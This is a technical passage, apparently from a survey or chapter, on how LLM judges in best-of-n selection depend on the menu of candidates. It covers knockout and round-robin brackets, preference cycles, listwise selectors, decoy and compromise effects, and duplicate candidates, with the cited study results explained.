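With eight candidates, a round robin takes 28 matches, while a knockout takes seven because each match eliminates one candidate. If the judge gives the same verdict whenever it compares the same pair, and its preferences contain no cycle, one candidate beats all the others and wins from any place in the bracket. The pick then depends only on a fixed ranking, so adding or removing losing candidates cannot reverse it.

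A cycle removes that guarantee. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With only A and B on the menu, A wins. With all three, one candidate sits out the first match and then wins overall. For example, if B sits out, C beats A and then loses to B. The bracket therefore determines the winner, even though the judge prefers A to B throughout.

Random verdicts can have a similar effect even without a cycle. With the win rates from the round-robin example, A beats B 60% of the time when they are the only candidates. If C joins and meets A first, B wins the tournament 62.5% of the time and A only 33%. With a randomly drawn bracket, B still wins more often than A, about 45% of the time against 42%, because C eliminates A far more often than it eliminates B.

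Guan and Du tested how much the bracket affects accuracy by drawing five random brackets for each problem. With GPT-5.2 as the generator, accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination ranged from 80.7% to 84.0%. They attribute the small spread to problems with several correct candidates, where another correct candidate can still win if an unlucky draw eliminates one. If so, the winning candidate could change often with little effect on accuracy.

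They also tried other formats on 300 chess problems in which the model had to complete a legal move. Single elimination chose correctly on 70% of the problems, and double elimination, in which a candidate is out only after two losses, on 72.3%. A Swiss tournament, which pairs candidates with similar records over a fixed number of rounds, reached 70.3%. A full round robin scored by matches won reached 75.7%, close to the maximum of 80%, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate.

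If verdicts were fixed and there were no ties or cycles, a knockout and a round robin, which counts wins, would always pick the same candidate. The round robin was correct on 17 more problems than the knockout, so the two picked different candidates on at least 17 of the 300 problems. Some of these differences could come from cycles, from the coin tosses that settle tied matches, or from verdicts that changed when the verifiers judged a pair again.

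### How often model judges produce cycles

A baseline for the measured rates is a judge that tosses a coin for every pair. It would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested sets of three answers to the same instruction, each written by a different model. The judge compared every pair twice in each order, and the team averaged its preferences. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent in 4.0% of cases when the three models differed clearly in ability and in 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were inconsistent in 21–23% of cases however far apart the models were, which is not much better than chance. Both judges date from 2023, and newer ones may do better. GPT-4-Turbo's higher rate for closely matched models still matters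 for best-of-n selection, where one model writes all the candidates.

Guan and Du's verifiers, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared solutions sampled from one generator. Between 89% and 98% of triples were transitive, depending on the verifier and the aspect it judged. These rates are for single verifiers, but the tournament decides each match by a vote among five. A majority can have cyclic preferences even if no voter does, as the ballots in the discussion of Arrow's condition showed, so we can't infer from these rates how often the tournament's verdicts form a cycle.

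In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) found no strict cycles when six small models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma 3 12B, judged 200 school texts for readability and 200 student essays for quality. Each model compared pairs in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. The remaining inconsistencies all involved ties. Most often, a model couldn't separate A from B or B from C but did separate A from C. This happened in between 4% and 29% of triples and is reasonable if only A and C differ enough for the model to tell them apart.

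Much of the conflict between these results comes from how the studies treat close pairs. Counting an unstable verdict as a tie removes the pairs most likely to complete a cycle. But a knockout has to advance one candidate from each pair, and in Guan and Du's system a coin toss decides when the verifiers' two verdicts disagree. If all three pairs among three candidates were tied, the coin tosses would create a cycle a quarter of the time. Brocai and Becker's finding is therefore more reassuring for a round robin that can record ties than for a knockout. A third candidate can still affect the choice in that round robin, because its matches can give one of two tied candidates more points than the other.

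The remedy for cycles depends on their cause. If they come from random departures from one consistent ranking, repeating each comparison and taking the majority verdict will remove most of them. Repetition won't help if the judge's preferences are themselves cyclic. Nor can it remove position bias if the answers always appear in the same order. Xu and colleagues found more inconsistency on instructions where the order of the answers changed the verdict. But GPT-4-Turbo was also sometimes inconsistent on instructions where swapping the answers changed none of its verdicts, so position bias can't be the only cause.

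Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, studied how the rate of cycles changes with the number of items. Three models of seven or eight billion parameters compared households in need of housing and, separately, patients in an emergency department. In a simulated ranking with noisy comparisons, the share of triples that form a cycle falls roughly as 1/n² as the number of items n grows, but in the models' judgments it stayed about the same.

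That contrast is weaker evidence of structure than it looks. The simulated items are evenly spaced, so adding items widens their range and leaves most triples far apart and easy to order. The real comparisons used random subsets of one fixed pool, and a random subset has, on average, the same share of cyclic triples as the whole pool, whether or not noise causes the cycles.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) make a stronger case for structure. They had seven open-weight models choose between every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks: picking the funnier joke, the more populous city, the longer-lived isotope, and the person whom a runaway car should hit. The models answered repeatedly, under four wordings and with the items in both orders. The researchers measured how far the choices fell short of strong stochastic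 transitivity and compared the shortfall with that in 1,000 simulations of a judge with one noisy ranking. The simulated win rate could rise with the gap between two items in any way that fitted the data.

In nearly every combination of model and task, the shortfall was too large for a single noisy ranking to explain, and it remained when the wording and order stayed fixed. In the fixed conditions, the average excess ranged from almost nothing, for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, to about nine percentage points, for OLMo 3 7B on the runaway car. Some of the excess came from particular items. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, 14% of the triples that included Denver violated the condition, compared with 6% across the task.

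Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model switches among several consistent rankings from one answer to the next. In most cases, assuming several rankings predicted held-out choices at least as well as assuming one, though they note that correlated noise could produce a similar pattern. The language models couldn't declare a tie, and the items were not sampled answers to one prompt. The test is still relevant to average win rates as well as knockouts, because strong stochastic transitivity is the condition that prevents reversals under an average win rate. For these models, an engineer can't assume that condition holds or expect repetition to restore it.

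### Listwise prompts

A listwise judge reads the whole menu at once, so its preference between A and B can change from one menu to another. Four distinct candidates can form eleven menus of two or more. There are 2⁶ × 3⁴ × 4 = 20,736 ways to pick one candidate from each menu, and only 24 of them follow a fixed ranking. A listwise judge could in principle follow any of the 20,736, and its picks could also depend on the order of the list.

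GenSelect, a method from Toshniwal and colleagues, is one such judge. The system first shortens each solution to a summary, because full reasoning traces gave no significant benefit in early tests. It then prompts a reasoning model to group the solutions by final answer, rule out those with clear errors, and check the rest for precision and logic. The model compares the remaining solutions and picks one. Because these steps explicitly relate the candidates to one another, a different set of rivals can change which errors and contradictions the model examines.

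For each of the 256 competition problems described earlier, QwQ-32B judged 64 of its own solutions. GenSelect took five calls per problem, one for each of the four groups of sixteen and one for the final, whereas a knockout between pairs would need 63. GenSelect was correct on 72.1% of the problems. When QwQ-32B judged each solution separately, it was correct on 69.1%, or about eight fewer problems. A majority vote reached 68.4%, and a vote weighted by a separate reward model reached 66.8%.

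Using the extra calls for selection can also work better than using them to generate more solutions for a vote. With the stronger model DeepSeek-R1-0528, sixteen solutions followed by sixteen rounds of selection gave 87.1%, while a vote over 32 solutions gave 84.4%. But a vote over eight solutions did slightly better than four solutions followed by four rounds of selection.

Smaller models need training to do this well. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model, rewarding it for selecting a correct solution. Each prompt had two to sixteen candidates, of which at least one and at most half were correct. Training raised the model's selection accuracy from 48.8% to 65.0% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, with candidate solutions generated by the untrained model. An untrained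 eight-billion-parameter selector reached 65.8%, and a majority vote reached 63.3%.

The training set could include up to four menus for the same problem, each with a different sample of solutions. A solution's correctness does not depend on the other solutions on the menu, so the reward discourages the selector from preferring a wrong solution to a correct one on any menu. But every correct solution earns the same reward, so a selector that switched between two correct solutions whenever a third solution changed would lose no reward in training, and the switch would not affect its accuracy.

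When Toshniwal and colleagues changed the number of solutions GenSelect compares at once from two to four, eight and sixteen, accuracy was 72.1%, 72.6%, 72.3% and 72.1%. This is good evidence that larger groups do not make the judge less accurate, but it does not show that the same candidate wins at each size. At least one candidate was correct on 85.2% of the problems, so a version with 72.1% accuracy misses an available correct solution on about 13% of them. If two such versions missed on different problems, only one would be right on about 26% of the set, and their accuracy would still be identical. Where both were right, they could still deliver different correct solutions. To measure how often the winner changes, an engineer has to record which solution each version delivers and compare them problem by problem.

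## Attraction and compromise effects from inferior and extreme candidates

A listwise judge's pick could in principle depend on the other candidates in many ways, and research on human choice suggests two to test for. In the attraction effect, adding an inferior option raises the share of choices going to the option that dominates it. In the compromise effect, adding an extreme option raises the share going to the option that is now in the middle.

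### Both effects on one diagram

Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, use a hiring task that illustrates both effects. A recruiter needs a nurse and gives equal weight to years of clinical decision-making and years of patient care. One applicant, the target, has 3 years of clinical decision-making and 6 of patient care. Another, the competitor, has 6 years of clinical decision-making and 3 of patient care.

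A third applicant with 2 and 5 years then joins them. The target is better on both axes, so there is no reason to hire the third applicant. The competitor is not better on both, because the third applicant has 5 years of patient care to the competitor's 3. This makes the third applicant the classic decoy, and the attraction effect predicts that the target's chances improve. A decoy with 5 and 2 years should help the competitor instead.

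If the third applicant has 1 year of clinical decision-making and 8 years of patient care, no applicant dominates another. The third applicant has the most patient care and the least clinical decision-making, the competitor has the reverse, and the target lies between them. The compromise effect should then favor the target.

Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto documented the attraction effect in consumer choices in 1982. They presented it as a violation of regularity, because the target's share rose when they added an option. Itamar Simonson described the compromise effect in 1989. Researchers have since reported the attraction effect in policy choices, gambles, frogs and amoeboid organisms. Some attempts to reproduce it have failed, but according to Valkanova and Yordanov, it appears consistently when experimenters keep the main features of the original design. Best-of-n selection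 departs from that design because sampled answers aren't described by two numbers.

### Which conditions the effects break

Suppose a selector picks the target and the competitor half the time each. If adding a decoy changes the split to 60% for the target, 38% for the competitor and 2% for the decoy, both regularity and IIA fail because the target's share has risen. If the split becomes 48%, 37% and 15% instead, regularity holds because both original options have lost share, but IIA still fails because the odds of the target against the competitor have risen from 1 to about 1.3. The compromise effect can also violate both conditions or only IIA. With a deterministic selector, either effect violates contraction consistency if adding the third option moves the pick from the competitor to the target.

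The difference between the two splits helps an engineer find the cause. A system that sends each request to one of several judges at random could produce the second split but not the first, even if each judge has a fixed ranking. Random utility models, which include such mixtures of rankings, satisfy regularity and so rule out a rise in the target's share, as *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) explains.

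The attraction and compromise effects also differ in how many options it takes to cause them. *DeepHalo* (2026) presents a neural model of choice in which an option's utility is a sum of contributions from the other options on the menu, singly and in combination. A decoy raises the target's utility on its own, whereas compromise requires the joint contribution of two extremes. A test that only adds one extreme can't separate these effects, because the middle option might have gained from the added extreme alone. The experimenter also needs a menu that includes the added extreme but on which the same option is not in the middle.

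### Why a losing option might matter

One explanation is that people judge a difference relative to the range among the available options. Rescaling scores within the batch, covered in the discussion of highest-score rules, has the same effect. If candidate A scores 10 and 4 on two criteria and B scores 6 and 7, then with only these two candidates, each has a rescaled score of 1 on the criterion where it leads and 0 on the other, so they tie. Adding a decoy that scores 9 and 2 widens the range on the second criterion from three points to five. This shrinks B's lead there from 1 to 0.6, and A wins by 1.4 to 1.

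Other decoys of this kind never hurt A. If A dominates the decoy and B doesn't, the decoy's score on the first criterion must lie between B's 6 and A's 10, so the range there stays the same. The decoy can widen only the range on the second criterion, which shrinks A's deficit there. Rescaling can also produce a compromise effect. Adding an extreme candidate that scores 2 and 9 puts B in the middle, and B then scores 1.1 against 1 for each of the others.

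Simonson's explanation was that people look for a choice they can justify. They can justify picking the target because it is better than the third option in every way, which isn't true of the competitor. A middle option is also easier to defend than either extreme. This explanation could plausibly apply to a judge that writes out its reasoning before it picks.

Loss aversion is a third explanation. Suppose people compare each option with every other and count disadvantages twice as heavily as advantages. Three options score (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3) on two attributes. The middle option is one point ahead on one attribute and one point behind on the other in each comparison, so it gets 1 − 2 = −1 twice, for a total of −2. Each extreme gets −1 against the middle and 2 − 4 = −2 against the other extreme, for a total of −3. The middle option wins, although it would tie with either extreme if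 only those two were on offer.

Researchers have not settled on one mechanism for either effect. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026), which applies the compromise effect to the pricing of AI services, finds that researchers agree only that the effect arises when trade-offs are difficult. A language model could also make the same choices for different reasons than people do, such as having learned them from human text.

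### Adding up ranks produces attraction but not compromise

An engineer might have judges rank the candidates on several attributes, such as accuracy and clarity, and then add up the ranks. Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, analyse a rule of this kind. With n options on the menu, the best on each attribute gets n points and the worst gets 1. The rule multiplies the points by the attention that the attribute receives, a number γ between 0 and 1. The probability of picking x is

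P(x, M) = Σ γ(a) V(x, a) / (kN), with the sum running over the attributes a,

where V(x, a) is the number of points that x has on attribute a, k is the number of attributes, and N = n(n + 1)/2 is the total number of points on each attribute. Any remaining probability goes to choosing nothing.

Suppose x leads on attribute a, which gets attention γ(a) = 0.4, and y leads on attribute b, which gets γ(b) = 0.5. Without a decoy, y is ahead, with 0.4 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.4 weighted points to x's 2 × 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3. Now add a decoy that ranks between x and y on a and last on b, so that x dominates it. This puts x ahead, with 3 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.2 points to y's 0.4 + 3 × 0.5 = 1.9, because the decoy widens x's lead on a from one place to two but leaves y's lead on b at one. In general, this reversal happens exactly when γ(b)/2 < γ(a) < γ(b).

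Basu Mallik and colleagues define attraction as this reversal of order, which is a weaker effect than the one Huber's team reported. In the example, the probability of x falls from 21.7% to 18.3%, while the probability of y falls further, from 23.3% to 15.8%. Under this rule, no option's probability can rise when a menu grows from two options to three. The rule can therefore explain why a system that always delivers the top scorer would switch from y to x, but not why the target's share would increase.

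The same rule can never make the middle of three options the favourite. If x is first on a and last on b, and y is the reverse, the middle option z is second on both. Whatever the attention weights, z's total is the average of the other two totals, so it can't exceed both. With equal attention, all three tie. Awarding 1, 2.5 and 3 points instead of 1, 2 and 3 would break that tie in favour of z, so the result depends on equal steps between ranks. An engineer who finds a compromise effect in a system that adds up ranks in equal steps should therefore check whether the judges' rankings changed with the menu.

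### Experiments on earlier language models

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues asked in *Instructed to Bias* (2023) whether instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, makes it more prone to human biases. To test the decoy effect, they had models choose a frying pan, phone, car or house from options listed with a price and a quality rating. The bias score was the target's share of choices with a decoy present minus its share without one. They ran every order of the options and computed separate scores for targets that were the more expensive or the cheaper of the original pair.

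| Model family | Version | Expensive target | Cheaper target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Base | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| GPT-3 | Tuned (text-davinci-003) | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| T5 | Base | 0.02 | −0.15 |
| T5 | Tuned | −0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | Base | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | Tuned | 0.24 | −0.03 |

Itzhak and colleagues concluded that tuning introduces or amplifies bias, but the evidence on decoys is mixed. A model that picked at random would score about −0.17, because the decoy gives the target two rivals instead of one, and the base GPT-3 model scored close to that. A model that recognised the decoy as inferior and otherwise kept its preferences would score zero, so a rise from −0.17 to zero could be an improvement in judgement. The clearest signs of attraction are scores of 0.20 and 0.24, but each of those models had a negative score for the other kind of target.

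Valkanova and Yordanov found more consistent attraction a year later. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo to choose applicants for six jobs, each with two equally important qualifications, as in the nurse example. They averaged the results over all six orders of the applicants, with 100 answers per order for GPT-4. The decoy raised the target's probability of being chosen for every job with GPT-3.5 and for five of the six with GPT-4, and the average increase was larger with GPT-4. Adding a warning about decoys to the prompt did not remove the effect. Because the decoy raised the target's own probability, these results violate regularity as well as IIA.

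GPT-4 showed no significant effect for the mechanical engineer, but when the decoy had the same degree as the target, the target's probability rose for that job too. Across the jobs, decoys that both main applicants dominated had little influence. GPT-4 also showed strong signs of a compromise effect, for example when the third applicant had 1 and 8 years. GPT-3.5 showed weaker signs of one. GPT-3.5's attraction effect was stronger when the decoy had the same gender as the target, although gender was irrelevant to the job.

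Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, tested several GPT models for attraction, compromise, similarity and repulsion effects. In repulsion, a decoy makes the target less popular. The models showed all four effects, though in a somewhat different pattern from humans. The other options also influenced the models when they wrote suggestions or lists of pros and cons, which is closer to how people use these models. Because the same models showed both attraction and repulsion, an engineer can't assume that an inferior candidate always helps the one that dominates it.

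Human results are a poor guide to what a model will do, even when the model imitates a particular person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" by giving a language model a person's answers to more than 500 questions. Their 19 preregistered studies covered 164 outcomes and included tests of attraction and compromise effects. The correlation between twins and their human counterparts averaged only 0.20 across all outcomes. The team also lists excessive rationality as one of the twins' five distortions. This could mean that attraction and compromise effects are weaker in twins than in people, but an average over 164 outcomes can't establish that.

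### When the options are full articles

*The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation* (Liu and He, 2024) came closer to best-of-n selection by using full articles instead of numbers. Nine models rated the credibility of three articles about a COVID-19 treatment on a five-point scale. One article was correct, the target contained misinformation, and the third was either an obviously false decoy or a random article. Each model rated the articles 45 times per prompt, either in a fresh prompt or with its ratings from earlier searches still in the context.

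The published ratings for Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku in the longer sessions duplicate those of another model, so only seven models can be compared, giving 21 results per format across three topics. In the longer sessions, with earlier ratings in view, the decoy significantly raised the target's rating in twelve cases and lowered it in three. In fresh prompts, it raised the rating in five and lowered it in six. On one topic, the decoy raised GPT-4o's average rating of the target from 3.02 to 3.51 in the longer sessions, but only from 3.06 to 3.14 in fresh prompts, which was not significant. The decoy had no consistent effect among 617 people who did a similar task.

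A best-of-n judge normally starts with a fresh prompt, so the mixed results are the more relevant ones. The study also can't isolate the role of dominance. The random article was often credible, so replacing it with a false one changed the overall standard of the set as well as adding a decoy. The models rated the articles instead of picking one, so a higher rating for the target would change a selection only if it exceeded the correct article's rating.

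### Twelve models choosing between portfolios

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured changes in odds rather than picks. In June 2026, they had twelve models choose between two investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, a measure of risk. They then added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the first two. The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning. For seven open-weight models, the researchers read the scores behind the answer directly. For most of the commercial models, they estimated the probabilities from repeated answers. They corrected for the position of each option.

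Their index is 2/(1 + exp|D|), where D is the shift in the log-odds between the two original portfolios when a third is added. IIA requires a shift of zero, which gives an index of 1. The average index ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. If the shift were the same on every menu, those figures would mean the third portfolio changed the odds by a factor of 15 for Gemma and 1.2 for Llama.

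Gemma looks far less stable in this comparison, but it also has much stronger preferences. Buchanan and Foster estimated how many nats one extra unit of utility, roughly one percentage point of return, adds to each model's log-odds. Dividing a model's shift by its estimate converts the shift into points of return.

| Model | IIA index | Equivalent shift, nats | Nats per point of return | Equivalent shift, points of return |
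|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 2.7 | 1.48 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.301 | 1.7 | 0.38 | 4.5 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.503 | 1.1 | 0.28 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.802 | 0.4 | 1.04 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 4.2 |

The conversion is rough because it starts from an average index, but it reverses the order of Gemma and Llama. A third portfolio shifts Llama's odds only slightly, but Llama's preferences are so weak that the shift is equivalent to more than four points of return. The pick changes only if the shift exceeds the initial gap, so Llama's picks could be less stable than Gemma's. The figures for GPT-4o and Claude also include some sampling noise, which makes the shift look larger.

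Each model's ranking of the portfolios was more stable than the strength of its preferences. The models always identified a portfolio that was better on both counts, and their pairwise choices rarely formed cycles. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the third portfolio's influence on a model shows in its picks only when the model is nearly indifferent. They also report a strong link with position bias, but the evidence is thin. Across the twelve models, the correlation between their index for IIA and their index for equal treatment of identical options is only about 0.24.

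This tested IIA rather than attraction, because both original portfolios dominated the third, so neither was the natural target, and the index does not measure the direction of the shift. In the hiring study, decoys of this kind made little difference. The two findings are compatible because a large change in odds can be a small change in probability. For example, if an option's share against its only serious rival rises from 95% to 98%, its log-odds rise by almost one nat.

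Training can reduce menu dependence. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to have chosen attitudes to risk. When the training covered little beyond that preference, the IIA index was 0.355 for a nearly risk-neutral target and 0.587 for a more risk-averse one. A broader procedure also penalised changes in the odds when a dominated portfolio joined the menu, and it raised the index to 0.948 and 0.800 respectively. The test portfolios were not in the training set, but the task was the same, so the results don't show that the improvement would extend to judging text.

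### Whether reasoning protects against decoys

The portfolio experiment did not let models reason before answering, although current systems often use judges that do. Buchanan and Foster let four models reason in a side test. Position bias grew in all four and changed direction in one. Preferences became stronger in all four, while risk aversion rose in two and fell in two. The test did not measure the effect of adding a third portfolio, so it does not show whether reasoning makes the choice more stable when an option is added.

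Recent studies of newer models have focused on influences other than decoys. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested twelve models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash with reasoning switched on. The "context" it varied was a cue that stressed either pleasure or function, and the options stayed the same. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested how preselected defaults and social influence affect agents that operate software through its graphical interface. More reasoning weakened the effect of defaults mainly in larger models and strengthened social influence mainly in smaller ones. Since reasoning may reduce one influence and increase another, its effect on decoys needs to be tested separately.

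### Inferior and extreme answers on a menu

For sampled answers, someone first has to choose the axes. Suppose that in the boiler example they are detail and clarity. A is a detailed reply with running costs and payback times, and B is shorter and clearer. A third reply is almost identical to A but stops mid-sentence at the length limit. A dominates this truncated copy because it is more detailed and clearer, but B doesn't, because the copy still has more detail than B. Valkanova and Yordanov give a similar example from recruitment, where an applicant's outdated CV can act as a decoy for the current one.

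An extreme candidate might be a reply that lists every possible risk and refuses to recommend anything before three inspections. If A plainly recommends a repair and B recommends one subject to conditions, the cautious reply makes B the middle option. Similarly, a reply five times as long as the others could make the longer of the other two the middle option in length. The attraction and compromise effects together could explain the original reversal if D was a truncated copy of A, which would have helped A, and E was the very cautious reply, which would have helped B.

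Neither effect can occur with a pointwise judge that gives each candidate a fixed score, unless the system rescales the scores within the batch. A pairwise system can show attraction even though its judge never compares three answers at once. Suppose the candidates are A, B and a truncated copy of A, and the judge prefers B to A 52% of the time. The judge prefers A to the copy 95% of the time, because the truncation is easy to spot when the two are compared, but it prefers B to the copy only 60% of the time. A's average win rate is then (48% + 95%)/2 = 71.5%, and B's is (52% + 60%)/2 = 56%, so adding the copy makes A win. B would still win if the system instead counted how many opponents each answer beats more than half the time.

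The evidence for these effects among sampled answers is indirect. Most of the experiments gave the model two numbers per option, and the hiring prompts stated that both mattered equally. Sampled answers have no agreed attributes. If brevity counts, for instance, a truncated copy beats its original in one respect and is no longer a classic decoy. Numbers may not be essential, since Valkanova and Yordanov cite a 1999 study that found attraction when people judged job candidates from video. But the medical articles, the closest material to sampled answers, gave mixed results in fresh prompts. A truncated copy also resembles its original and may be picked in its place. Rajput and colleagues found an effect in that direction with similar labels.

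An engineer can test for attraction without measuring attributes. They delete the same amount of useful material from A and from B, then ask readers to confirm that each damaged copy is worse than its original in every respect they care about. One menu contains A, B and the damaged A, and the other contains A, B and the damaged B. Both menus have three candidates, one of them damaged, so menu size can't explain a difference between them. IIA predicts the same odds of picking A over B on both menus. Attraction predicts higher odds on the menu with the damaged A, and the similarity effect predicts lower odds there.

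## Similar and duplicate candidates, and the number of candidates

Candidates in best-of-n selection commonly resemble each other closely, because one model writes them all from one prompt. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 language models answer each of 100 open-ended queries 50 times at a temperature of 1.0. They compared the responses using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each response's meaning. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to a query had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses paired at random from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of those pairs answered different queries, so part of the gap exists because responses to the same query share a topic. At a temperature of 2.0, with a filter against improbable tokens, 61% of cases were still above 0.8.

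*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that 50 responses to the same prompt were similar to one another for every model in the study. In *NoveltyBench* (2025), ten samples from Claude 3 or GPT-4o contained fewer than three distinct responses on average.

*DeepPrune* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared solutions to problems with a definite answer. Four reasoning models each wrote 16 solutions to each of more than 100 problems, giving 120 pairs per model for each problem. On average, over 80% of the pairs had the same final answer, and for GLM-4.5-Air 94.5% did. At 80%, nearly five of the six pairs in a menu of four would match. Solutions with the same answer can still have very different texts. The similarity of two solutions' first 700 tokens was only slightly better than chance at predicting whether they would reach the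 same answer.

### Red buses and blue buses

Luce published the choice axiom in 1959, and the economist Gérard Debreu objected to it in a review the following year. His example was a choice between a Debussy quartet and two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony under different conductors. Transport researchers know the problem as the red bus and the blue bus. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time, and the bus company then adds an otherwise identical blue bus. Luce's axiom keeps the odds between the car and the red bus even, and the commuter has no reason to prefer either bus, so each option gets a third. Adding a bus that differs only in colour therefore reduces the predicted share of driving from a half to a third.

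The same thing can happen to a selector that picks A 60% of the time and B 40%. The table shows what happens when the generator also produces an exact copy of B, under Luce's axiom and under a rule that ignores duplicates.

| Menu | A | B | Copy of B | Odds of A against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 60% | 40% | – | 1.5 |
| Copy added, Luce's axiom | 43% | 29% | 29% | 1.5 |
| Copy added, duplicates ignored | 60% | 20% | 20% | 3 |

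When the menu holds A, B and a copy of B, with strengths 6, 4 and 4, Luce's axiom gives A a share of 6/14. The odds between A and B are unchanged, so IIA holds, but the user now receives B's text 57% of the time instead of 40%. With one A and seven copies of B, A's share would be 18%. On the three-candidate menu, a selector that ignores duplicates keeps A's share at 60% but doubles the odds of A against each copy of B, a shift of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. An engineer who measured only the odds would therefore reject this selector and accept the one that let the copy reduce A's share.

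A selector that sometimes picks A and sometimes B can't meet both requirements and also treat identical texts alike. If A keeps its 60% and the odds stay at 1.5, B must keep its 40%, so the copy gets 0% even though its text is identical to B's. A selector that always picks the candidate with the highest fixed score avoids this conflict, because if A outscores B, it also outscores every copy of B.

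In a pointwise system, the effect of a copy depends on where the randomness comes from. If the judge's grades vary from call to call, a copy of B gets its own grade, so the same text has a second chance to win. Luce's formula describes this case exactly if the noise is independent and follows an extreme-value distribution. Storing the grade and reusing it for identical text removes the second chance. If A and B tie for the top grade, a random draw among the tied candidates picks A half the time, but only a third of the time once B has a copy. Drawing among distinct texts keeps A at half.

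### Elimination by aspects

Most similar candidates are not exact copies. Elimination by aspects, a theory the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1972, covers partial similarity. The chooser picks one aspect at random, with a probability proportional to its importance, and discards every option that lacks it. The chooser repeats this with the remaining aspects until one option is left. Aspects that all the remaining options share make no difference, because they eliminate nothing.

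Suppose that in the boiler example A recommends a repair, an aspect with a weight of 6. B and C both recommend a replacement, with a weight of 3. B alone mentions a grant and C alone gives a timetable, each with a weight of 1. When only A and B are on the menu, B's aspects add up to 4, so A wins 60% of the time. With C added, the weights total 11. A wins if the first aspect is the repair, with probability 6/11, or 55%. B wins if the first aspect is the grant, or if it is the replacement and B then beats C, with probability 1/11 + ½ × 3/11, or 23%. The odds of A against B rise from 1.5 to 2.4 because C takes more probability from B, which it resembles, than from A. This change is called the similarity effect.

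The result depends on how much B and C share. A would get 43% if they had no aspects in common, as under Luce's axiom, and would keep its 60% if they shared all their aspects. Kohli and Jedidi (2015) note that the multinomial logit model, which is Luce's formula with the strengths written as exponentials, is a special case of elimination by aspects.

The theory satisfies regularity, so it can't account for a decoy that raises its target's own share. But a copy of B can split B's share and leave A with the largest share, just as "feline" split the share of "cat" and left "dog" ahead.

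### Independence of clones

Voting theorists have a separate condition for duplicates, called independence of clones, which Nicolaus Tideman introduced in 1987 for elections in which voters rank the candidates. Two candidates are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) defines the condition as requiring that removing one clone not change the winner, unless the removed clone was the winner, in which case the other clone must win. The equivalent condition for a random selector is that adding a copy of B changes neither A's probability of being picked nor the combined probability of B and its copies.

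*From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that we can restate with twelve verifiers ranking four answers, two of which, A1 and A2, are clones.

| Verifiers | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A1, A2, B, C |
| 2 | A2, A1, B, C |
| 4 | B, C, A2, A1 |
| 3 | C, A2, A1, B |

If the system counts only first places, B wins with four. Deleting A2 gives its two first places to A1, which then wins with five. Instant-runoff voting avoids this change of winner by repeatedly eliminating the answer with the fewest first places and transferring its votes. It eliminates A2 and then C, and A1 beats B by eight to four, as it would without A2.

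Independence of clones doesn't determine which clone should win. Nine of the twelve verifiers prefer A2 to A1, but the runoff picks A1. Berker and colleagues study a stricter condition, composition consistency, which requires the rule to also choose the best clone from the winning set. This matters for sampled answers because one of two near-duplicates may contain an error that the other avoids.

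Selecting by average win rate also fails the condition, and adding a copy of even the worst candidate can change the choice. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and C 70% of the time, and B beats C 85% of the time. A leads with an average of 65% to B's 62.5%. Adding a copy of C raises A's average to 66.7% and B's to 70%, because B beats C more often than A does.

Instant-runoff voting, Ranked Pairs and Schulze are independent of exact clones. But Delemazure proved that with four or more candidates, none of these rules is always independent of approximate clones, however close the resemblance. In data from Scottish elections, figure skating and deliberation experiments, removing a candidate was less likely to change the result the closer it was to being a clone of another. Near-duplicates are therefore a smaller problem under these rules than one might conclude from the proof alone.

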